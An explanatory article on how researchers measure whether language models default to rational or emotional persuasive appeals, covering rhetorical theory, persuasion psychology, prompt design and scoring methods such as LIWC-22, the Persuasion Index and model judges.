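# Do language models differ in their default use of rational and emotional appeals?

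## Rational appeals, emotional appeals and where a model's style comes from

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude, often write persuasive text, such as advice on whether to see a doctor, a letter asking for a refund, or the case for a carbon tax. Users rarely specify what kind of argument they want. The answers still mix evidence and reasoning with appeals to emotion, and the mix can differ between models, even those from the same developer. Researchers have begun to measure these differences, using terms mostly from classical rhetoric and social psychology.

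Take two messages that urge a neighbour to fit a smoke alarm (the figures are invented):

- "In a study of 2,000 house fires, people died half as often in homes with a working alarm. An alarm costs about as much as a takeaway meal."
- "Imagine waking in thick smoke with your daughter asleep at the far end of the hall, and no way to reach her."

The first makes a rational appeal, which tries to persuade with reasons, evidence, numbers or causal explanation. The second makes an emotional appeal, which tries to persuade by arousing a feeling, here fear. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a similar pair about plastic pollution in *Persuasion Index*, a scheme for scoring persuasive text. A third message might mention that the local fire chief has an alarm on every floor of her own house. That would be a credibility appeal, which points to expertise, character or a trusted source.

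The distinction between rational and emotional appeals comes from Aristotle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Rhetoric*, he held that a speech can persuade through the argument itself (logos), the listener's emotional state (pathos) or the speaker's character (ethos). For Aristotle, ethos came only from what the speaker said in the speech, not from an existing reputation. Present-day scoring schemes also count references to experts and institutions as ethos.

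### Why the two kinds need separate scales

One sentence can make both a rational and an emotional appeal. "Forty children in this county died last year in homes without an alarm" gives a number and arouses pity and fear. EBSCO's *Theories of Persuasion* (2021) treats numerical evidence as both logical and useful for making a speaker believable.

Separate scales for rational and emotional appeals distinguish the sentence about the forty children, which makes both, from "You should get a smoke alarm", which makes neither. A single scale from rational to emotional would put both sentences somewhere in the middle. It could also hide a difference between models. If one model makes six rational and three emotional appeals per thousand words, and another makes two and one, emotional appeals are a third of the total for both, but the first model makes three times as many per thousand words.

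Some evidence from language models suggests that rational and emotional appeals can increase together. In *Mind What You Ask For*, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2025) asked twelve models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for rational arguments in one condition and emotional arguments in another. The models generally used more words associated with thinking, such as words for insight and certainty, when asked for emotional arguments than when asked for rational ones. Causal words were the main exception. Word counts can't show that the reasoning was better, but the result is hard to fit on a single scale from rational to emotional.

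### How readers process an argument

Counting the appeals in a text does not measure how readers respond to it. The best-known account of that response is the Elaboration Likelihood Model, developed by the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo. *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (Petty and Cacioppo, 1986) defines elaboration as the extent to which a person thinks carefully about information relevant to the issue. This depends on motivation, such as whether the outcome affects them, and on ability, such as whether they know enough to judge and can concentrate. When both are high, people weigh the merits of the arguments, and their attitudes change by what the model calls the central route. When either is low, people rely on simple cues, such as an attractive speaker, and their attitudes change by the peripheral route. The two routes are regions of a continuum, since most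 readers do some thinking. Attitudes that change through careful thought last longer, predict behaviour better and are more resistant to later counterarguments.

Rational and emotional appeals can each work through either the central or the peripheral route. Gong and colleagues come close to pairing rational appeals with the central route and emotional appeals with the peripheral one when they write that emotional appeals work mainly through peripheral routes.

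Rational arguments can persuade people who don't weigh them. *The Elaboration Likelihood Model* (Petty, 2020) describes a 1984 experiment in which students read a case for raising tuition fees, either at their own university or at a distant one. Some read three strong arguments, some read three weak ones, and some read all six. Students whose own fees were at stake judged the arguments on their merits, while the others assumed that more arguments made a better case, so adding the weak ones helped persuade them. A chatbot's list of eight reasons could therefore sway an inattentive reader by its length, although a scorer would record eight rational appeals and no emotional ones.

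People can also think carefully about emotion. Petty and Briñol (2015), in *Emotion and persuasion*, review experiments in which the same feeling worked in different ways depending on how hard people were thinking. In a 1993 study, viewers saw an advertisement for a pen during either a funny or a neutral television programme. Some expected to choose a free pen afterwards, which gave them a reason to pay attention, while others expected to choose coffee. Both groups liked the pen more after the funny programme. The good mood improved the attentive viewers' attitudes by producing more favourable thoughts about the pen, while it improved the other viewers' attitudes directly.

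Another experiment put people in a happy or sad mood and had them rate a happy or sad story. Sad readers rated the sad story higher than happy readers did, presumably because they took their sadness as a sign that the story was effective. If mood had been only a cue, sadness would have lowered the ratings. Fear appeals work in a similar way. Fear is unpleasant, so if it were only a cue, it should put people off the message. But it tends to persuade when people conclude that the threat is serious and that the recommended action would avert it, which takes some thought.

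Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) challenged the elaboration likelihood model's division into two routes and argued for a single route, in which cues and arguments both serve as evidence for a conclusion. Simply Psychology's *Elaboration Likelihood Model* cites a 2015 meta-analysis of 134 effects that broadly confirmed the model's central prediction, but also cites the complaint that the model is hard to falsify because it is so flexible. The complaint has some force, since the same variable can be a cue, an argument or a bias. Whether there is one route or two, nobody can tell from the appeals in a text how readers will process them.

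### Cialdini's six principles

Some studies of language models use a finer list than Aristotle's. The psychologist Robert Cialdini sorted attempts at influence into six principles, which he explains, with examples, in Influence at Work's *The Science of Persuasion*:

- Reciprocity: people feel obliged to return favours. In one study, diners who got a mint with the bill tipped about 3 per cent more.
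- Scarcity: people want more of what they can have less of, as when Concorde ticket sales took off the day after British Airways announced the end of its London–New York service.
- Authority: people follow credible experts.
- Commitment and consistency: people who have agreed to something small are more likely to agree to something larger in the same vein.
- Liking: people prefer to say yes to those they like, which often means those who resemble them or pay them compliments.
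- Social proof: people are readier to do what many others have already done.

Cialdini later added a seventh principle, unity, which is the influence of a shared identity. The principles don't match the three appeals one to one. Authority is close to a credibility appeal, and Gong and colleagues classify scarcity and reciprocity as emotional. Social proof is harder to classify, because a claim like "Nine in ten households on this street have an alarm" is a statistic that also encourages the reader to keep up with the neighbours. Two studies that use different lists can therefore describe the same paragraph differently.

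### Profiles, persuasiveness and manipulation

A model's persuasion profile is the set of rates at which it uses each kind of appeal over a stated set of prompts. Researchers can measure these rates by counting words, using human coders, or using a model judge, which is a language model that labels other models' texts. A model's default style is its profile when the prompt does not specify which kind of appeal to use. Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues used a baseline prompt like this, which asked for "arguments to change someone's mind" without specifying the kind. The default depends on the prompts as well as the model. The same model may well argue differently about the death penalty than about bedtimes, so a profile from one set of questions may not hold for another.

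Persuasiveness is how far a text changes people's attitudes, so measuring it requires readers, ideally with their opinions recorded before and after. Two models could be equally persuasive while using quite different rhetorical strategies. Models with the same rhetorical profile could also differ in the quality of their evidence. Gong and colleagues state that their scores describe rhetorical strategies and do not determine whether a claim is true or an inference valid.

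A high rate of emotional appeals does not amount to manipulation either. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, a paper largely from Google DeepMind, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) define manipulative output as output likely to change people's beliefs, preferences or behaviour by exploiting cognitive biases or misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade their decision-making. They define rational persuasion as offering relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence, and add that good deliberation takes relevant emotional information into account.

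Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) groups most proposals by whether they treat it as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure, and finds difficulties with all three. If every non-rational influence were manipulative, it would be manipulative to show smokers a graphic warning that told them nothing new, or to ask someone to imagine being treated as they treat others. Robert Noggle's 1996 proposal looks more useful for scoring texts. On his account, a manipulator tries to give someone mental states that fall short of the standards for them, such as a false belief or an emotion that does not suit the situation. LibreTexts' *Legitimate Appeals to Emotion* gives the example that anger is appropriate towards someone who has badly abused a subordinate, but not towards someone who came to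 a meeting three minutes late after stopping to help an accident victim.

By that standard, a photograph of a diseased lung on a cigarette packet is an acceptable emotional appeal, because smoking does cause the harm it makes people fear, and the people who see it are deciding whether to smoke. By contrast, a headline announcing that a medicine "doubles the risk" of a stroke, when the risk has gone from one in 100,000 to two, is accurate but causes alarm out of all proportion to the danger. A subtler case from the encyclopedia is the surgeon who quotes a 90 per cent survival rate, knowing that patients are less likely to agree to the operation if told of a 10 per cent fatality rate. Both figures are true, and whether the choice between them is manipulative remains in dispute.

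Dow states in *The Persuasive Use of Emotions* that persuasion should convince people on grounds that help to justify the conclusion, and that its methods need not be dispassionate. Both claims can hold only if feelings can sometimes help to justify a conclusion. Aristotle's account of anger shows how they might. He defined anger as a response to an undeserved slight, so a speaker who arouses it also claims that someone has slighted the listener without cause, and that claim can be true or false. Actual messages often mix rational and emotional appeals. El-Sayed and colleagues describe a fitness coach who cites proven health benefits and shames the client's body in the same session. A profile would record both appeals, but someone would still have to judge which of them was objectionable.

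### Where a model's style could come from

Developers build a chat model in stages, and its style could come from any of them. In the first stage, a network learns to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of writing. The collection includes charity appeals, court judgments, advertisements and forum arguments, so the network becomes able to argue in all these ways. At this point it mostly continues whatever text it receives in a similar style, but it may still lean toward certain kinds of appeal. If most of the writing about vaccines cites studies and most of the writing about animal shelters tells sad stories, the model's arguments on those subjects will probably do the same.

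All training after that is called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model to imitate example answers. If those examples often give numbered reasons or open with a sentence of sympathy, the model will learn to do the same. In preference tuning, people or other models compare answers to the same prompt, and training makes the model more likely to produce answers like the preferred ones. Even if the raters aren't thinking about persuasion, a preference for warm replies could lead the model to offer encouragement more often, and a preference for thorough replies could lead it to give more evidence. Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues assume that training increasingly rewards models for pleasing people instead of for being correct, but their experiment did not test this.

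Safety fine-tuning teaches a model to refuse harmful requests or avoid harmful conduct. It often uses example answers and comparisons too, so it differs from other fine-tuning mainly in purpose. It might make appeals to guilt or fear rarer. It might also lead the model to refuse or present both sides instead of arguing for one, which would leave fewer appeals of every kind to count.

Developers' published rules give some idea of their aims. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) prohibits using its models for manipulation or to undermine human autonomy. OpenAI also says its models should by default be objective and not steer users with an agenda, though users and developers can override most of its guidelines. The first version went further, with default behaviours that included "Don't try to change anyone's mind", according to the commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026),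 Anthropic asks for a model that is honest, thoughtful and caring. The honesty properties it lists include being non-manipulative, as the blogger thezvi notes in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*. Rules like these could discourage some emotional appeals, but a model could follow all of them and still argue mostly from sympathy, provided that the sympathy was warranted.

The last influence is the system prompt, which is text that a developer places before the user's messages. It involves no training, so the model's parameters stay the same. The developer of a weight-loss app can ask for cheerful encouragement, while the developer of a legal research tool can ask the same model for bare citations. Anyone who tests a model through a consumer product is therefore also measuring the effect of the company's instructions.

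Because a model's style has so many possible sources, comparing two finished chat models cannot alone show which stage produced a difference between them. A more direct test is to compare one model before and after a single stage, using the same prompts and system prompt. Outsiders can run this test only if the developer has released both versions.

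## Choosing prompts that show a model's default style

Many prompts leave the choice of appeals open, and a model's default style can depend on which one it gets. Researchers have mainly used four kinds: a bare request to change someone's mind, an instruction to be as persuasive as possible in a live conversation, a request to paraphrase a text, and an ordinary question that doesn't ask for persuasion.

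### Four kinds of prompt

In a bare request, the researcher asks the model for arguments defending a given answer to a question. Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues did this with issues such as the death penalty and illegal immigration. The model writes a one-sided case without any information about the reader. This method is easy to repeat and its results are easy to compare, but few people use chatbots quite this way.

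In a live conversation, a model's choice of appeals can also depend on the other person's replies. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had UK adults discuss political issues with models, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, that were instructed to win them over to one side. Some of the models received only a basic prompt, "Be as persuasive as you can", while others received a named strategy, such as storytelling or giving facts and evidence. The basic prompt leaves the choice of appeals open, but a model trying to be as persuasive as possible may not argue the way it usually does. The conversations lasted seven turns on average, and a participant who keeps asking for sources will probably get more of them.

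A default can also fall well short of a model's abilities. GPT-4o (March 2025) made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to provide information, and fewer than ten with the other prompts. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a prompt asking for information made Claude Sonnet 4 more persuasive than a plain prompt, but gave no advantage across the four models overall. Perhaps some models already supply most of their evidence unprompted.

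Ordinary questions come closest to everyday use. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) turned popular Reddit posts into questions, such as why so many people now develop gluten intolerance when humans have eaten bread for thousands of years, and had models continue the conversation. But an explanation of gluten intolerance contains causal reasoning whether or not it is meant to persuade, and a scorer may well record that reasoning as a rational appeal. The instruction also asked for the next response that an AI would make, so the answers partly reflect each model's predictions about how an AI would talk.

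A model's default style can depend on the prompt. Suppose the subject is whether a town should close its high street to cars. A model asked to change a shopkeeper's mind has to take a side, and might cite trade figures from other towns. If asked "Should our town close the high street to cars?", the same model may set out both sides without recommending either. If asked to paraphrase a leaflet about a child hit by a van, it starts from the leaflet's emotional appeal. All three answers would be defaults, but comparing one model's first answer with another model's second would mostly be comparing prompts. Poungpeth and colleagues found that adding an instruction to persuade changed the mix of techniques that the same five models used.

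### Asking only for a paraphrase

The main work on paraphrasing is the Persuasive-Pairs dataset, introduced in *Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language* (2024). Pauli, Augenstein and Assent collected short passages that were likely to contain persuasive language, taken from news articles with propaganda techniques, clickbait, Reddit debates, appeals for a charity and US presidential debates. In April 2024 they had GPT-4, Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B rewrite these passages to sound either more or less persuasive at about the same length. When asked to make a plain headline about a brewery giving leave to new dog owners more persuasive, Llama 3 wrote one that began "Get paid to pamper your new pup!"

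Three people judged each of the 2,697 pairs, choosing the text with more persuasive language and rating the difference as marginal, moderate or heavy. Their agreement was fairly good, at 0.61 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers then trained a small model to predict these ratings on a scale from −3 to 3, and its predictions correlated with the human scores at about 0.85.

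They used this scorer to compare five models, adding Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B, on 200 new passages. In separate prompts, they asked each model to make every passage more persuasive, make it less persuasive, or just paraphrase it. All five could raise or lower the amount of persuasive language on request. When asked only to paraphrase, all five lowered it on average, and the two Llama models lowered it more than GPT-4 did. Human raters confirmed the drop for Llama 3.

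The passages came from sources that use a lot of persuasion, and a clickbait headline has much more room to become calmer than to become more excited. The result might therefore reflect the choice of passages rather than a restrained default. Testing dry passages as well would show whether the models tone everything down or pull every text towards the middle.

The scores also measure the strength of persuasive language, not its kind. A rewrite that dropped a frightening image could get the same score as one that dropped a statistic, so Persuasive-Pairs cannot show whether a model leans towards rational or emotional appeals. Its models are also long out of date, but their sensitivity to instructions probably carries over to newer ones. When the system prompt told Llama 3 that it was a tabloid journalist, its plain paraphrases were typically more persuasive than the originals. Of three right-wing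 politician roles, only the centre-right one still made the text less persuasive on average. GPT-4, asked for more persuasive text, used considerably more persuasive language when the researchers removed the length limit.

### Changing the recipient, the motive and the language

The recipient of a message can also change which appeals a model uses. In *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text*, Pauli, Barrett and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, DeepSeek R1 and several versions of Llama and Qwen. They used 300 requests, half for personal messages and half for political arguments. Each request came in two versions that differed only in the recipient's gender. For example, the models had to write a message persuading a female or male coworker to swap lunch shifts, and an argument to a female or male audience for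 letting 16-year-olds vote.

GPT-4o acted as the judge and compared the two answers on 19 categories. These were the three classical appeals, Cialdini's six principles, assertive ("agentic") and warm ("communal") language, three kinds of goal, and five tones such as polite and playful. For each category it gave a whole number from −3 to 3, where a positive score meant that the first text had more of it. Judges can favour whichever text comes first, so the researchers ran each comparison twice, with the order swapped, and combined the scores:

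s = ½(s₁ − s₂)

Suppose the woman's version gets +2 for emotional appeal when it comes first, and the man's version gets −1 when the order is reversed. The combined score is 1.5 towards the woman's version. A judge biased only towards the first text would give +1 both times, and the scores would cancel out.

Across the models, answers for women tended to make more emotional appeals and to be warmer, more polite and more affectionate, while answers for men tended to make more rational appeals and to be more direct and assertive. In messages about learning a language together, for example, Llama 3.3 mentioned careers and a new skill to a brother and quality time to a sister. The differences were consistent but small, totaling roughly two to four points per model across all 19 categories, or 0.1 to 0.2 points per category. GPT-5 showed a significantly larger total difference than GPT-4.1 in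 the messages, so even models from one developer can adapt to the recipient to different degrees.

The direction of the finding appears reliable. A second judge, Qwen2.5 72B, produced a similar pattern for Llama 3.3's answers, and replacing words like "woman" with neutral ones barely changed the scores. Human readers also found the women's versions warmer and the men's more practical overall, though they often disagreed about individual pairs. The size of the effect is less certain because the system prompt described the model as a skilled rhetorician who could persuade different target groups, which may have encouraged it to tailor its answers. The prompt also limited answers to two or three sentences, so the study did not measure the model's default style without instructions.

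No model refused to write a message, but some refused many of the political arguments:

| Model | Refused overall | Female audience | Male audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77.0% | 84.7% | 69.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 58.7% | 64.0% | 53.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 43.0% | 46.0% | 40.0% |
| Each of the other ten | 0–1.3% | 0–1.3% | 0–1.3% |

The researchers left the first three models out of the results for arguments, leaving ten. Those ten may not be typical, since refusals can bias a comparison. The models might have refused less often if the request had not targeted one gender, but the researchers did not test this.

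Without a version of the prompt that left out the recipient's gender, nobody can tell whether a model's default style is closer to the one it uses for women or the one it uses for men.

The same researchers also varied the sender's motive by adding a reason to each message request, introduced by "because" for a sincere motive and "pretending that" for an insincere one. Claude Opus 4.1 refused 35 per cent of the insincere requests, so they dropped that model. Some of the other models' messages hardly changed with the motive, but overall the insincere messages contained more emotional appeals and were more playful and less formal. The motive seems to matter less than the recipient's gender. For Llama 3.3, the judge found no difference in any category in 23 per cent of the pairs that varied the motive, compared with 6 per cent of those that varied gender.

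The researchers tested only GPT-5 mini across languages, giving it instructions in English and collecting answers in 16 languages. The gender pattern appeared in all of them and was larger in Chinese than in any other language except English. Its size did not track gender inequality in the countries where those languages are spoken. Japanese and German messages were more formal and polite than English ones, which scored higher in most other categories. The judge was less dependable in this test. When the researchers translated the answers into English and scored them again, the total gender difference usually changed by 2 to 14 per cent, but for Vietnamese it changed by about half.

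Islam (2026), in *Who Gets Which Message?*, found related audience effects in climate messages written by GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large 2.1. Messages for men and younger people were more assertive, and those for women and older people were warmer. The differences grew when the prompt also gave a theme and a region. A default therefore holds only for a stated audience, language and task, and none of these studies can support a general claim that one model is more emotional than another.

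### Settings to fix and settings to vary

A comparison should cover many topics, because Poungpeth and colleagues found far more encouragement in conversations about mental health than in those about marketing or politics. It should also cover both sides of each issue. For example, the case for cutting foreign aid may rest on budget figures and the case against it on stories about the people it helps. If each model chose its own side, models with different opinions could appear to have different styles.

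Response length also affects which appeals a model uses. A three-sentence limit leaves room for a statistic or a story, while a longer answer can include both. But some models write much more than others when the prompt sets no limit, and that is part of their default style. Running the prompts once with no limit and once with a target length would separate differences in length from differences in the choice of appeals.

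Models usually choose each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. The same prompt can therefore produce a statistic on one run and an anecdote on the next, which is why Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues ran each prompt 60 times. Repeating a prompt is no substitute for testing more topics, because 60 answers on one issue only show how the model handles that issue. Researchers should also record the temperature. Islam used GPT-4o's default settings but set the temperature of the other two models to 0.7, so differences between the three could partly reflect the settings.

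Many recent models can also reason at length before they answer, and users or developers can often choose how much. The amount of reasoning may change a model's style, so each reasoning setting needs its own profile. The exact version matters as well. *PieArena* (2026), a comparison of models in negotiations, notes that a model name with a date refers to a fixed version, while the developer may update a model whose name has no date. Two researchers who use the same undated name a few months apart may therefore be testing different models.

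The last choice is whether to test a model through its consumer app or through the application programming interface (API), which lets programmers send prompts without the app's own instructions. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical prompts both ways to versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini between March and May 2026. On average, accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher through the API, and repeated answers agreed slightly more often. Adding system prompts that people had circulated as the apps' own, or changing the temperature and reasoning settings, did not reliably remove the gap. The tests covered knowledge, social bias and flattery, but not persuasive style. Style may still differ between the API and the app, so claims about the app need to be tested there.

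### A prompt set for comparing defaults

A set of prompts for comparing two models in English could start with 60 topics: 20 public policies, 20 personal decisions and 20 practical matters such as fitting a smoke alarm. For the high street, the prompts would be:

- "Write a message to persuade someone that our town should close its high street to cars."
- "Make the case to someone for closing our town's high street to cars."
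- The same two requests for keeping the street open.
- "Should our town close its high street to cars?"
- "What do you think about closing our high street to cars?"

The first four prompts ask for persuasion, with two wordings for each side, and the last two are ordinary questions. Six prompts for each of the 60 topics gives 360 prompts. Each model would answer every prompt five times with no length limit and five times with a request for about 200 words, for a total of 3,600 answers per model.

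A further check would replace "someone" in the first request with "my brother" or "my sister" for 20 of the topics, on both sides of the issue. Five answers to each of these 80 prompts would add 400 answers, for a total of 4,000. Comparing them with the answers for "someone" would show whether the model's style for an unspecified recipient is closer to its style for a brother or for a sister.

Every prompt should start a new conversation through the API, with no system prompt, a dated model version, and the developer's default temperature and reasoning setting. Researchers should count refusals and two-sided answers separately instead of dropping those prompts. If one model made more emotional appeals across the topics, in both persuasion requests and ordinary questions, researchers could say it has the more emotional default in English for an unspecified reader. If the difference appeared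 only in persuasion requests, the claim should cover only those.

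## Scoring a text for rational and emotional appeals

Researchers can score a text for rational and emotional appeals by counting words from a dictionary, applying a fixed set of rules, asking people to code the text, training a classifier, or using another language model as a judge. These methods can disagree about the same sentence, so a finding that one model uses more emotional appeals than another depends partly on the scoring method.

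### Counting words with LIWC-22

Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC) is a program from the 1990s that grew out of research on language and health. The current version, LIWC-22, has a dictionary of more than 12,000 words, word stems, phrases and emoticons, sorted into over 100 categories that can overlap. The program looks up every word of a text and reports the percentage that falls into each category. A 200-word answer with six emotion words scores 3 per cent for emotion.

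The most relevant LIWC categories here are cognition, which covers words about thinking, and affect, which covers words for positive or negative feelings and judgments. LIWC also gives summary scores, such as analytical thinking and emotional tone, but its developers haven't published the formulas, so outsiders can't check which words produced a given score.

Hunter and Grant (2025), in *Is LIWC reliable, efficient, and effective for the analysis of large online datasets…?*, checked LIWC-22 by hand on 2,771 words from eight users of a white nationalist forum. When the program put a word in the cognition, affect or emotion category, it was right at least 96 per cent of the time. But it missed many words that belonged in its categories, finding 88.5 per cent of the cognition words but only 60.8 per cent of the affect words and 41.7 per cent of the anger words. For example, the affect category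 includes "important" but not "matters", and the cognition category includes "true" and "false" but not "fact".

At those rates, the dictionary would count about 88 cognition words and 61 affect words in a text that has 100 of each, making the text look more rational than it is. Comparing two models on the same category is safer, because the dictionary misses the same words for both. But a model that describes fear in unusual words would still score as less emotional than one that writes "afraid".

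The percentages may not apply to chatbot answers, because the sample was small and extremist forum posts are quite different text, but the same kinds of error probably occur. LIWC-22 ignores most context, so it can count "happy" in "not happy" as positive emotion and "mad" in "they're mad about each other" as anger. It also doesn't identify whose feeling a word describes. "The minister was afraid of losing" and "You should be afraid" each contain one fear word, but only the second appeals to the reader's fear.

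LIWC's developers argue that such errors matter less in larger collections, since someone who uses "mad" affectionately will probably use other positive words too. Hunter and Grant reply that this won't always hold, because word choice also depends on the audience, genre and topic. More text reduces the effect of random errors, but not the error from a word that the dictionary always leaves out.

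Even a perfect dictionary wouldn't detect whether an argument is sound. "Because" only signals that a reason is coming, and "I think" often just softens a claim. "Fit an alarm, because I think fires only start on Tuesdays" contains both "because" and "think" but gives a worthless reason, while "Homes with working alarms had half as many deaths" contains neither and gives a much better one.

Counting emotion words has a similar problem, because the count partly reflects the topic. An answer about supporting a bereaved friend might repeat "grief", "sad" and "loss" while calmly explaining what to expect in the first year, with no attempt to arouse those feelings in the reader. Giving both models the same prompts removes much of this effect, although a model that often repeats the words of the question would still score higher.

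### The Persuasion Index

The Persuasion Index, which Gong and colleagues released in June 2026, looks for more specific features than LIWC does. It has 55 sub-features, grouped into 15 dimensions:

- **Rational:** evidence, specificity, logic and cohesion, argumentation, and opponent's view.
- **Credibility:** authority, politeness, commitment and style.
- **Emotional:** sentiment, impact, engagement, reciprocity, scarcity and urgency, and propaganda.

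The program detects these with word lists, patterns for things like numbers and web addresses, and existing resources, including some LIWC categories. The researchers used GPT-5.4-mini to help extend the word lists, but the lists are now fixed and scoring uses no generative model, so the same text always gets the same score.

Some sub-features only record whether something is present. The others use a formula that gives a score between 0 and 1:

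score = 1 − e^(−kr)

Here r is the number of matches per 100 tokens (roughly, words), and k is 0.5. Two matches per 100 tokens give an index of 1 − e^(−1), or 0.63, and eight give 1 − e^(−4), or 0.98. Going from eight to sixteen would add less than 0.02, so the index would barely differ between a model that uses a device heavily and one that uses it twice as much.

A single match can give a short text a high score. One match in a 25-token message gives r = 4 and a score of 0.86, while one match in a 200-token answer gives a score of only 0.22. Longer answers tend to score higher on the present-or-absent features because they have more chances to include a phrase like "studies show". Comparisons between models should therefore use answers of similar length.

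A dimension's score is the average of its sub-features, some of which count the same words. "Because" is on the lists for causal connectives, premises and cause-and-effect cues, so a single use can raise several rational scores. "According to" counts towards evidence, authority and propaganda, so citing a source can raise the rational, credibility and emotional scores at once.

To test the index, the researchers paired high-scoring texts with low-scoring ones and asked an annotator, who couldn't see the scores, which text in each pair showed more of the dimension being scored. The annotator agreed with the index on 249 of 289 pairs, or 86.2 per cent; guessing would give about 50. Agreement was perfect for sentiment (20 of 20) and good for evidence (17 of 20), but weaker for specificity (13 of 20). These pairs are fairly easy to judge because the two texts have very different scores, whereas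 two current models might differ much less.

The researchers also split each word list in half and scored the same texts with each half. The average scores from the two halves had a correlation of 0.90 for 30 sub-features and 0.97 for the dimensions, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. These figures mostly show that common kinds of words stay common whichever half of the list is used.

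Comparing texts requires that the same texts score high with both halves of a word list. Many sub-features did badly on this test. The correlation between halves was 0.84 for fear and threat words, but only 0.14 for structural reasoning, which includes "because", and 0.08 for threat severity. This may be partly because only one half of a list contains its most common word. Gong and colleagues recommend drawing conclusions from the dimensions and treating single sub-features with more caution.

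### Human coders and Cohen's kappa

People understand negation and can usually tell a sad subject from an attempt to make the reader sad. Researchers therefore test the other methods against human judgments, normally from several people who rate each text independently.

Ji, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *A Generalizable Rhetorical Strategy Annotation Model Using LLM-based Debate Simulation and Labelling*, recruited 355 college-educated English speakers to rate arguments for their use of four strategies: causal, empirical, emotional and moral argument. After training and a quiz on the strategies, each participant rated ten arguments on a five-point scale from "definitely not using" to "definitely using" each strategy. The researchers kept arguments with at least three raters and averaged the raters' scores.

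The main drawback of human coding is the time it takes. If three people each spent a minute on each of 8,000 texts, the coding would take 400 hours of work. People also disagree, even on small questions. When three of the Persuasion Index's creators judged whether 218 words and phrases belonged in their proposed categories, all three agreed on only 67 per cent.

The usual measure of agreement between two raters is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

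κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures how much two people agree beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. Suppose two people read 100 messages and record whether each makes an emotional appeal. Both answer yes for 40 messages and no for 40. They disagree on the other 20, each answering yes to ten. They therefore agree on 80 per cent of the messages. Since each answered yes half the time, they would agree on 50 per cent by chance. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.60.

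Kappa can be low for a very common or very rare appeal even when the raters nearly always agree. Suppose they also code the 100 messages for rational appeals, which almost every message makes, and for scarcity, which almost none does:

| Appeal | Both yes | Both no | Split | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 89 | 1 | 10 | 90% | 0.11 |
| Scarcity | 1 | 89 | 10 | 90% | 0.11 |
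| Both pooled | 90 | 90 | 20 | 90% | 0.80 |

The average of the two separate kappas is 0.11, but pooling all 200 decisions gives a kappa of 0.80. The pooled kappa is high because the raters agree that rational appeals are common and scarcity is rare, which they could know without reading the messages closely. They barely agree on which messages are the exceptions, so the separate kappas are low. A study that makes a claim about emotional appeals should therefore report the kappa for emotional appeals alone and how often each rater found them.

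### Training a classifier

A classifier learns from texts that people or models have already labeled, and can then label new texts with little computation. To build one, Ji and colleagues had language models debate 146 controversial topics, with instructions to use or avoid a particular strategy. The models produced 11,420 arguments of about 63 words each. GPT-4o rated every argument five times, each time in the role of a person with a different age, sex, race, education and party affiliation. The researchers averaged the ratings and trained RoBERTa, a small language model, to predict the averages.

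The classifier learned GPT-4o's ratings well, but those ratings matched people's less closely. The figures below are rank correlations, which show how similarly two sets of scores order the same arguments:

| Strategy | Classifier and GPT-4o | GPT-4o and people |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 0.87 | 0.61 |
| Empirical | 0.93 | 0.62 |
| Emotional | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| Moral | 0.94 | 0.72 |

The high numbers in the first column are therefore weak evidence that the labels are right, since a classifier that copied GPT-4o perfectly would copy its mistakes too. Ji and colleagues argue that language models are more reliable annotators than people, but labels can be consistent without being accurate, and five roles played by one model could easily make the same mistakes.

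The classifier predicted GPT-4o's ratings nearly as well on non-political topics, so it had not simply memorised the language of politics. Its category definitions still limit how anyone can use its results. The empirical category includes anecdotes as well as statistics, so the story of one child who died in a fire would count as empirical even if the writer told it to frighten the reader. The moral category includes some of what other schemes call emotional, such as appeals to compassion. A model that often appeals to justice might score low for emotion here but high in a scheme with only Aristotle's three appeals.

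### Using a model as the judge

A model judge's labels depend on the definitions and the scale in its prompt. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) studied how people's beliefs shifted during conversations with GPT-5. They had GPT-5.1 score each of GPT-5's messages for logos, pathos and ethos, using 0 for absent, 1 for somewhat present and 2 for dominant.

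This rubric is easy to apply, but its scores can be misinterpreted. A model whose messages all score 1 for pathos has the same average as one that scores 0 half the time and 2 the other half, though their styles are quite different. The judge may also take the word "dominant" as a reason to compare the appeals with each other. Adding statistics to a frightening message might then lower its emotional score, even though the frightening part hasn't changed.

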